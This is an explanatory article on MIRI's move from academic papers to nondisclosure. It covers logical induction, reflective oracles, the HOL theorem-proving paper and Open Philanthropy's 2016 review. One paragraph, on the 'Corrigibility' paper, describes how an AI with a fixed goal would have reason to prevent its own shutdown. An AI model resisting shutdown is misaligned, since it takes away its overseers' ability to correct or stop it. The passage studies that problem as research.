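# MIRI's publication strategy: from academic papers to nondisclosure by default

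## What is MIRI, and why did it begin writing academic papers?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks from AI systems more capable than people. Its main technical subject has been alignment, the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue what its designers intend. In the mid-2010s, its researchers wrote up mathematical work on alignment for academic workshops, conferences and journals. They then gave such papers less priority, and in November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them. People who follow its theoretical work mostly read it on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and seldom in academic literature.

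In its first ten years, MIRI mostly posted its ideas on a public website instead of sending them to journals. This was partly its choice, but academic reviewers also rejected papers, and the work often fit the available venues poorly. Choosing not to write for academics was different from choosing nondisclosure, because the ideas were still public.

### From advocacy to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI", an older name for alignment work.

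From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI's staff spent most of their effort building an audience. They ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on human reasoning. The LessWrong community grew out of these posts. He also wrote a Harry Potter novel online. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser credited the novel with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from that summer's fundraising drive.

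The institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and took its present name a month later. Its work changed too. Other groups now existed to warn the public about AI, and MIRI (2013) conceded that it could not match the prestige they drew from elite universities. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) proposed leaving most outreach and most strategy research to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, and doing more technical research.

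MIRI was a small organisation funded by donations. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080. According to its *2014 review* (2015), it received $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014 and produced 14 technical papers and reports. Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days later, he said the research team had three people, with a fourth due to join in August. He added that outsiders underestimated the small donors, who together made "a pretty big difference".

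### What agent foundations asks

MIRI took up agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself.

Suppose a reasoner is given a short computer program that will run for a thousand years and then print a single digit, and is asked to bet today on whether that digit will be a 7. The reasoner can read all the code, and the answer follows from it by logic alone, so observing more of the world wouldn't help. But the calculation is too long to finish in time. If the reasoner sees no pattern in the code, a sensible probability is about one in ten.

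Ordinary probability theory does not allow that one-in-ten estimate. Under its rules, if statement A logically implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The reasoner is certain of the code and the rules of arithmetic, so their probability is 1, and together they imply the digit. The true digit must therefore have probability 1 and the other nine digits probability 0. A reasoner could meet that standard only after finishing the calculation. A better theory would justify the one-in-ten estimate and explain how the probability should change as the reasoner works. For instance, if the reasoner proves that the program can print only odd digits, the probability of a 7 should rise to about one in five.

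Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. An AI system that rewrites its own code faces it too, because it has to judge how the new program will behave before running it. If the new program is more capable than the current one, the system can't fully simulate it.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares laid out the programme in a technical agenda that MIRI released in 2014. They posed three challenges: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes any first version will contain. Most of the questions they thought researchers could already work on belonged to the first. They also argued that a system's builders need a theory of why their confidence in it is justified, and that it is not enough for the system to seem to behave well.

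Soares put it more plainly in 2015, writing that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. When a questioner doubted that theory developed without feedback from real systems could ever be relevant, Soares cited Kolmogorov, the mathematician who formalized probability. He replied that Kolmogorov could not have told anyone the chance of his theory proving useful until he had worked out what "chance" meant.

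The work described in that reply has no experiment or running program to report, and many AI reviewers look for one or the other. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a discussion between MIRI's leaders and three sceptical outsiders, contains an early sign of trouble. One of the outsiders, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, disputed that people in AI generally acknowledged reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) as an important problem.

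### Where a result can appear

A researcher with a result of this kind has roughly five ways to put it before other people.

| Form | Check before it appears | Usual delay | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | None; readers object in the comments | Minutes | Regular visitors to the forum |
| Preprint | A moderator confirms that it is a scholarly paper on a suitable subject | Days | Researchers who search for the topic or follow the authors |
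| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, usually lenient | One to three months | People at a small meeting, often held alongside a conference |
| Conference paper | Several reviewers; leading conferences refuse most submissions | Three to six months | Researchers across the field |
| Journal article | Two or three referees, often over several rounds of revision | Months to years | Specialists, and academics elsewhere who trust the journal |

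In computer science, the leading conferences count for as much as journals or more, while in philosophy and mathematics journal articles count most. The same idea can start as a forum post, become a preprint and end in a journal, and many academics will read the preprint long before the journal publishes it. A mathematician who commented on one of Muehlhauser's posts in 2011 said that colleagues were only slightly more likely to open a preprint once a reputable journal had accepted it.

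### The case for papers, 2011 to 2015

MIRI's leaders were not convinced at first that they needed to publish in any reviewed form. Luke Muehlhauser raised the matter from outside, before he was an intern. His *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011) pointed out that after ten years the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and judged that it had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of 2001. He partly blamed the institute for never having presented that thinking in the language academics use.

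He gave five reasons to change. Donors, who could tell a journal article from a conference paper, would take the institute more seriously. Its views would look less like those of a cult. Staff would spend less time answering the same basic questions. Capable people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who would not risk their time on unreviewed work, might start to contribute. Academics would also offer criticism, some of it valid.

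Most of the post is about how much rewriting this would take. Muehlhauser went through Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky had used his own term, "volition", for what philosophers already discussed as informed desire. He called uncertainty "spread" and inconsistency "muddle". He also merged two ideas that philosophers distinguish, wanting the right means to a fixed end and coming to have different ends. The essay was not meant for a journal, as Muehlhauser said, but the comparison shows that an author would have had to learn the philosophical literature and argue within it, as well as change the formatting.

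A few weeks later, Muehlhauser made the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He noted that essays on personal websites seemed to have drawn more attention than comparable journal articles, that articles took much time and money, that journals were averse to novelty, and that it was easier to work with academics who already had standing. By December he was executive director and had adopted this view. He estimated that journals delayed publication by four months to two years, and complained that authors spent most of their time on revisions after the core ideas were already written down. He said that most of what the institute published should be blog posts and working papers. Commenters pushed back on both occasions. One argued that referees' criticisms turn a fairly good paper into a really good one. Another offered a counterexample, a doctoral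 dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers that named Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI* as one of its three inspirations, alongside works by Mill and Rawls.

By June 2012 Muehlhauser had given up both positions for one in between. He now thought that almost all the thinking about Friendly AI happened in conversation and on mailing lists, and that nobody was waiting for papers before making progress. He listed other uses for papers, but producing original research was not among them. Papers reached busy people who use peer review as a filter, showed that the institute could do serious research, and forced their writers to be clear and cite related work.

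The month before, Holden Karnofsky had explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute to donors. Among many complaints, he wrote that it seemed to produce few publications per person, that its core staff seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with theory, and that it had passed up chances to test itself by aiming for objectively impressive accomplishments. He suggested that it seek better endorsements and produce useful innovations, preferably ones that would sell. He did not specifically ask for journal articles, but a reviewed paper is one of the few objective signs of accomplishment available to a group that does pure theory. Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, replied that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not clearly answered in any of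 the institute's writing.

The turn to mathematics made papers easier to justify. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser gave four reasons for doing mathematical research: nobody else would do it, some strategic insights would come only from attempting it, it attracted exceptionally able people, and it gained more "traction with academia" than strategy research did. Yudkowsky had a narrower aim. He had little hope of handing results to some unknown AI project decades later, and wanted to gather a community of people who would do the research themselves. A paper that academics ignore has largely failed by Muehlhauser's reasoning, but by Yudkowsky's it has succeeded if it brings in a few of the right recruits, which a forum post might do just as well.

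Soares moved further towards academia than either of them. When asked in June 2015 what would change under him, he said the biggest shift would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". His default response to AI researchers who disagreed with him was to publish papers and attend conferences. His measures of success included the number of papers written, the number in conferences and journals, and the number in prestigious ones, but he also counted posts on MIRI's own research forum. Like Muehlhauser in 2011, he mentioned donors, and he thought many of them were excited to see peer-reviewed papers.

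Most of these reasons concern who would read the work and what they would think of its authors. Only the hope for criticism and the discipline of clear writing concern improving the research itself. This seems to me to make the strategy fragile more than flawed, because an organisation that writes papers to win attention and credibility can stop once it finds the people it wants by other means.

Secrecy was a minor part of the argument in these years. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that a textbook on Friendly AI should leave out anything that explained how to build dangerous systems. Soares acknowledged in 2015 that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner, but said the chance to build it on sound foundations was worth that.

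### Four ways to miss academic readers

A result can fail to reach academics at any of four points, and the documents up to 2015 show signs of trouble at most of them.

- Nobody writes it up. Muehlhauser estimated in 2011 that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for an author, the conceptual work already done. Soares still called writing "a huge bottleneck" four years later, with three researchers who also had workshops to run and recruits to assess. A shortage of hands and a decision to keep a result secret both end here, and from outside they look alike.
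- Someone writes it up but never submits it. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is an example, and so are technical reports that went no further than MIRI's website. The choice is the authors' own, though they may make it because they expect a refusal.
- Reviewers refuse it. Soares reported that various journals had rejected a number of MIRI's papers over their "weird AI motivation", and he expected this to ease as the subject became respectable. He gave neither titles nor a count, and his is the authors' side of the story. A rejected paper may also have been weak, or have gone to the wrong journal.
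- A venue accepts it and researchers ignore it. Steinhardt's doubt about reflection pointed to this danger, but in 2015 most of the technical papers were too new for anyone to tell. The evidence would have to come later, from citations and from outsiders who built on the work.

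## What did MIRI publish in its academic period, and where?

MIRI lists 80 papers, reports and notes first released between 2013 and 2021. It names a journal for ten of them and lists 46 only as preprints, drafts or technical reports on its own website. Nearly all the conference and workshop papers date from 2014 to 2017, and their venues covered fields as different as game theory, program verification and AI ethics.

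### Eighty items, year by year

The table counts each item once, under the year MIRI files it, normally the year of first release. A paper that appeared in several places goes in the leftmost column that fits, and an abridged conference version counts for the full paper. Book chapters have their own column because editors often invite them. The venues come from MIRI's own list, so any version MIRI never added would be missing. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) gave page numbers in the published proceedings for five of the eleven conference papers.

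| Year | Journal | Main conference | Workshop | Book chapter | Preprint, draft or report only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
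| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 46 | 80 |

The seven journal papers from 2013 and 2014 include a survey of proposed responses to AI risk, a study of how past predictions about AI turned out, a model of a race between AI developers and an article on embryo selection. None contains the mathematics of agent foundations, which was slower to reach journals. In February 2016, Andrew Critch released a generalisation of Löb's theorem, which concerns what a proof system can prove about itself. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper in 2019. A decision theory paper from 2017 appeared in a philosophy journal in 2020. MIRI lists a third paper, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, and the table counts it as a journal paper.

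MIRI is generous in what it counts as its own work in this list. One of the two main-conference papers from 2016, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, has authors from Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI said it had partly supported that collaboration. MIRI also lists its logical induction work three times, as the full paper, an abridged report and a conference version.

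The yearly total fell from 12 in 2016 to 7 in 2017 and 2 in 2018. MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, so most of the decline came before the announcement.

Soares once said that MIRI produced ten papers directly related to its technical agendas from January 2015 to March 2016. The list has twelve, of which nine are among the 14 items under 2015 and three date from February 2016. The other five items from 2015 are two historical case studies, a bibliography, an introduction to Löb's theorem and a workshop paper on how an AI might learn human concepts. Soares did not name his ten, but he may have left out a decision theory paper that MIRI had already released as a report in 2014. Either figure is respectable for a team with three researchers in mid-2015, though outside collaborators wrote or co-wrote several of the papers.

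### The AGI conference and the ethics workshops

Four of the eleven conference papers appeared at the annual conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), a small meeting for people who study general-purpose AI. Authors there presumably had less need to defend an interest in machines more capable than people. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares presented work on self-reference in self-improving agents. MIRI had two papers there in 2015. One adapted idealised models of prediction and action to worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

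The 2016 paper dealt with logical uncertainty. In many fast-growing sequences of numbers, the leading digit is a 1 about 30 per cent of the time, a regularity known as Benford's law. The paper gave an algorithm that learns to assign about that probability to a leading 1 when the numbers are too large to calculate. According to MIRI's newsletter, Evan Lloyd presented the paper on behalf of a MIRI-affiliated group in Los Angeles.

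Five of the eight workshop papers went to ethics workshops held alongside AAAI, a large general AI conference. "Corrigibility", by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, appeared at the 2015 workshop after MIRI had issued it as a report. The paper is about how to build an agent that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal ordinarily has a reason to prevent its shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the goal so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone switches it off.

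The first version of that remedy failed. In an email that Soares reproduced, Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress, because people had previously treated the danger of holding an AI's off switch as a joke. He thought the main benefit of such work was stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open. A workshop paper can do this as well as a journal article, although its authors get much less academic credit.

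### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, appeared at a more prominent venue, the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). It addresses a known problem in game theory that arises when two players meet repeatedly and each tries to learn how the other plays. Each player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using, gives every one some probability, and revises the probabilities after each round. If the opponent's real strategy is on the list, the player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", and the player will learn to predict the opponent.

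This is difficult because the opponent is learning too. Its strategy is to work out the best reply given its own list, and that calculation is usually more complex than any strategy on the list. A player could add the calculation to the list, but working out the best reply given the longer list would be more complex still. Game theorists knew of small classes of strategies that avoided this problem, and had proved that various larger classes could not.

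Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein escape it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program gives the oracle a description of some program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers whether the described program will output a 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer and may choose at random. (The full definition also covers programs that never finish, which the examples here do not need.)

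Such an oracle could not exist if it were unable to answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability one half. That equals the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer.

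The game of matching pennies has the same structure. Anne and Bob each show heads or tails. Anne wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Anne's program queries the oracle about whether Bob's program shows heads with probability greater than one half. It plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob's program makes the same query about Anne's, but plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

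Suppose the oracle always tells Anne yes. She always plays heads, so it must always tell Bob yes, and he always plays tails. But then Bob never plays heads, and the oracle should have told Anne no. If it always tells her no, she always plays tails, Bob always plays heads, and the answer is wrong again. Intermediate cases fail too. If Anne plays heads even slightly more than half the time, the oracle must always tell Bob yes. Bob then always plays tails, so the oracle must tell Anne no, which means she never plays heads. The oracle is consistent only if it answers each question with a fair coin flip, so that both players play heads half the time.

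Those are the probabilities of the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium arises without being written into either program, because each program picks its best reply to the other and the oracle is required to be right about both.

In repeated games the oracle breaks the regress, because a program that consults it can calculate best replies to other programs that consult it, so the best reply belongs to the same class as the strategies it answers. The class in the UAI paper contains every strategy an ordinary program could follow, and best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the class. No real computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but the three authors showed that it can be approximated as closely as desired.

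MIRI presented reflective oracles to several audiences. Besides the UAI paper and one at the AGI conference, it published a five-page account in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on logic, rationality and interaction. Soares called reflective oracles a strange tool to use in game theory, but they answered a question that game theorists themselves had asked. Of the results he discussed with Open Philanthropy in 2016, he thought this one had the best chance of a favourable review from outside experts, at least 40 per cent.

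### A theorem prover that can trust proofs about proofs

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, appeared in 2015 at the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving. It belongs to program verification, in which researchers use software to check mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended. The paper uses a proof checker built on higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language for mathematics. The checker accepts a theorem only when a complete chain of small logical steps leads to it.

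MIRI came to the subject through self-modifying AI. A program might be designed to replace itself with a new version only after it finds a proof that the new version is safe. If the new version follows the same rule, the old one must be able to infer that a statement S is true from the fact that a proof of S exists, even for proofs not yet found. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem show that a consistent proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs cannot justify that inference for every S from its own axioms.

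Fallenstein and Kumar justify it with an additional assumption, in three steps.

- They assume the existence of an extremely large infinite set, one whose existence the ordinary axioms cannot prove. With it they build, inside HOL, a mathematical structure in which all the ordinary axioms of HOL hold.
- They rely on the soundness of HOL, which means that anything provable from the ordinary axioms is true in that structure.
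- For each particular statement, their software produces a proof that the statement means the same thing in the structure as it does in ordinary use.

A user who knows that S is provable from the ordinary axioms can therefore conclude S. The prover gains a working tool for this inference, but it does not cover proofs that use the additional assumption, so it does not contradict Gödel's theorem. This limit matters for a chain of self-replacing programs, because each program might have to reason with weaker assumptions than the one before. The paper also implements "model polymorphism", a technique that Fallenstein devised in late 2012 to avoid this weakening. The technique requires an infinite hierarchy of large sets.

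One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers pointed out that the paper contained no worked example of a program that updates itself. The authors also did not seem to have built a checker that could run inside HOL and test proofs stored as data, which the intended use would need. Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, with support from the Future of Life Institute, but practical problems had slowed it and HOL itself needed development first. By August 2016 MIRI had lowered the priority of this research, and it had seen no major theoretical advance in the area since model polymorphism.

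Soares wrote that MIRI wanted to nudge the verification community towards tools for safety-critical software that adapts as it runs, and had no intention of building AI systems out of theorem provers. He recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, and one reviewer found only brief allusions to safety. In 2015 Soares had blamed some of MIRI's rejections on its "weird AI motivation". This paper said little about that motivation and appeared at a mainstream venue, but readers of the proceedings would have had little reason to connect the work with alignment.

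### Logical induction

Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It grew out of two preprints that MIRI posted in April 2016. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to respect observed patterns. After seeing many digits of pi, for example, a reasoner should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Soares found neither preprint compelling on its own, but he was interested that the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible. The attempt to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

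The full paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. The definition has four parts.

- Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence in a formal language, and must buy and sell shares at that price.
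- A slow process of deduction, like a theorem prover working through all possible proofs, adds to a stock of proved theorems each day.
- Traders see the prices and place orders. A trader counts as efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Every day one values each trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems so far allow. A trader exploits the market if those valuations never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit.

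A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. The main theorem is that a computer program can produce one.

The first example in "Logical Induction" is a reasoner who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader buys one share daily. Until the proof appears on day t, the trader risks at most 50 cents times t. From then on, every share is worth $1, so each new purchase earns a profit of 50 cents. Because the trader can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount, a market with that price is not a logical inductor.

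A claim about an uncomputed digit of pi is more interesting, because the right price is neither $0 nor $1. Suppose the reasoner charges 15 cents for each claim that a particular digit is a 7, and the digits' positions grow so fast that computing them soon becomes hopeless. A trader can sell shares and limit its possible loss by waiting for old bets to settle before placing many new ones. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand settled sales bring in $150 and cost $100. If the reasoner charges 5 cents, the trader can instead buy a thousand shares for $50 and collect $100. Either way, the profit grows without limit as more digits are computed, so a logical inductor's prices have to approach 10 cents. When the deductive process eventually settles a digit, the price of that claim moves to $1 or $0.

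This is the one-in-ten estimate that ordinary probability theory does not allow. It assumes, without proof, that the digits at those positions look random, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses past prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more common. If such a rule existed, traders would use it and the prices would come to reflect it.

The market's prices can also reflect a pattern well before anyone can verify its instances. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but run more and more slowly on larger inputs, and nobody may be able to prove in general that it stays in that range. Each case can be proved by running the program, though this might take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, once n is large enough, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 by day n, however long the run would take. They compare this to the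 mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

Self-referential sentences cause a problem for the market, as they do for the oracle. A sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, so no price would be stable. The paper therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there. The construction extends this idea to many traders by combining a growing number of them into one "supertrader" each day and finding prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

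"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm uses resources inefficiently, does not decide which questions are worth thinking about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. The algorithm has 12 of them, all of which follow from its being computable and resistant to exploitation. No method could have all 17, because some of them contradict each other.

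The right field to judge this work is less clear than it is for the oracle or the theorem prover. Philosophers had discussed the problem since I. J. Good raised it in 1950. The use of prices to combine predictions resembles a learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, and the limit on traders' running time comes from complexity theory. Few referees would know all of these areas well.

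### From confidential result to conference paper

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 to decide on a grant, and MIRI submitted logical induction as one of its five best recent results. Outside academics reviewed the other four but not logical induction, which Open Philanthropy said was because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano saw the result in a presentation and reviewed it for Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, the grant's primary investigator, listed it as a "secret result" in an email to MIRI that Soares later published. Unlike the general policy of 2018, this secrecy was temporary and covered a single result that MIRI was preparing for release.

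In August 2016, MIRI reported that it had spent much of the first half of the year writing up existing results and research proposals and coordinating with other researchers. It expected to do more writing in the following weeks and still had a backlog of technical results to write up, which it thought would help engage researchers in computer science, economics, mathematical logic and decision theory. Soares, who wrote the statement, was looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year.

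According to *Revisions*, MIRI's page of changes to its papers, the first abridged draft of the paper went online on 6 August 2016. On 6 September MIRI (2016) still described the result as unpublished and promised a preprint soon. It posted the full paper on 12 September and two revised versions in the next three weeks. That autumn Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, said that the paper was being submitted to journals, which he did not name, and that MIRI would announce any change in its status.

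The outcome was a short conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. They adapted it to that audience by explaining how the method differed from work in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, which the 2016 paper had listed among the fields it neglected. The new version also listed only the 12 desirable properties that logical inductors have and dropped the five others. For lack of space, it left out full proofs and referred readers to the preprint for them.

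MIRI revised the preprint once more in December 2017, and its publications list, which continues to 2025, still includes no journal for the full paper. MIRI did add the journals that eventually published Critch's paper and the decision theory paper, so the omission is good evidence, though not proof, that no journal version exists. The list doesn't include a reason. Editors may have rejected the paper, or the authors may have stopped seeking journal publication once they had a conference version and readers for the preprint. Length would have been an obstacle in any case, because the preprint's contents run to page 127 and most of the proofs are in the appendices.

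## What did outside experts make of the papers?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, asked twelve researchers to assess some of MIRI's best recent work, and concluded from their reports that most of it was competent but unimpressive. A year later it more than doubled its yearly funding for MIRI, largely because another expert had read MIRI's paper on logical induction and thought highly of it.

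Open Philanthropy's executive director was Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012. The judgments in its 2016 write-up are mainly those of Karnofsky and two program officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey.

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy looked at five results from 2015 and 2016, all on agent foundations. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" was the theorem-proving paper. "Inductive Coherence", on respecting logical relations between claims, and "Asymptotic Convergence", on learning from observed patterns, were the preprints that led to logical induction. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy. The fifth result was logical induction itself, which only Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed.

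Four technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, read the four written papers, two to each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven professors of computer science and a graduate student. Its breakdown by paper accounts for only seven outside reviews: one of the HOL paper, for which it struggled to find a qualified reader, and two of each of the others. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme and how it related to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

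In an email that Soares published, Beckstead explained that the outside academics would judge the arguments, their novelty, their difficulty, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. Only the advisers would judge whether more results of this kind would reduce the risk from AI.

Both groups' reviews were meant to help Open Philanthropy decide whether to fund more research by MIRI, whereas a referee judges whether a paper is good enough for a particular venue. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured work by newer staff, to learn what one more researcher might contribute, and avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped with. The HOL paper had already passed peer review at a conference, and a harsh review written for a funder doesn't prove that a workshop or journal would have rejected the others.

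### The verdict and the grant

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the notable exception, and opinions of "Optimal Predictors" varied widely. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would get much further.

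Most of the advisers doubted that making advanced AI safe required solving the agent foundations problems. They agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI powerful enough to transform society within twenty years. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, was the most optimistic of them.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. This was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received, and nearly a third of its 2015 spending. Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything were not about the papers. It distrusted its own assessment, wanted more variety in the field, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and felt it owed MIRI's staff something for the time they had spent on the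 review. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia. It thought it would quite likely renew the grant after a year, but did not expect to keep funding MIRI for more than two or three years unless the case for the research improved.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, called the comparison with a student "bemusingly unfair". He thought MIRI deserved credit for stating problems formally for the first time, even where the solutions then came easily. He also thought that work goes more slowly in a new field than in an established one. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about theory-building too. He argued that judging a definition requires asking whether it captures the original problem and what anyone can prove from it.

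### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) contains nine reviews of the HOL paper and the two preprints, five by outside academics and four by advisers. One adviser did not give permission to publish, and the reviews of the draft and of logical induction stayed private. In the published reviews, a paper could do well on its mathematics but badly on its choice of problem or its relevance to safety.

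Only "Asymptotic Convergence" drew serious criticism of its mathematics. The paper is about a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and learns the answers after delays that may grow without limit. The main theorem concerns an algorithm that consults a list of other forecasters. If one of them makes the best possible predictions given the evidence, the algorithm will eventually do as well as that forecaster.

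The first outside reviewer could not confirm the proof. One step relied on a bound on the probability that a random score reaches a certain number. Such a bound holds for a number fixed in advance, but the paper applied it to a number that itself depended on chance. In the reviewer's extreme example, the number is whatever score turns up, so the score is certain to reach it, yet the bound gives a probability below 1. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, posted clarifications. Soares's description of the clarifications covers two of the reviewer's other objections but not this one.

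Both outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought it achieved little, but they disagreed about the existing literature and how hard the result was. One cited research on delayed feedback going back to a 1989 book and said the paper misdescribed some of it. The other knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. Given this disagreement, whether a conference accepted such a paper would depend heavily on who refereed it.

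The first reviewer also asked why the authors had not used the standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares answered that the paper contained a counterexample. Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles the answers to a run of questions, and nobody sees the answers until the run ends. The next run is much longer and has its own coin toss. The best prediction is always 50 per cent. But after a run whose coin landed heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has been right about most of the questions so far. The standard method will therefore give that forecaster more weight in the next run, even though the forecaster has an even chance of being wrong on every question in it. Soares's reply looks right on this point, although the second reviewer doubted that the example justified abandoning the usual measure of performance.

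The other two papers got better reviews as mathematics. One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought its theorems seemed correct, and an adviser found it significantly better written than most of the conference submissions the adviser saw. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Someone with that background could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, but planning it required "nontrivial conceptual leaps".

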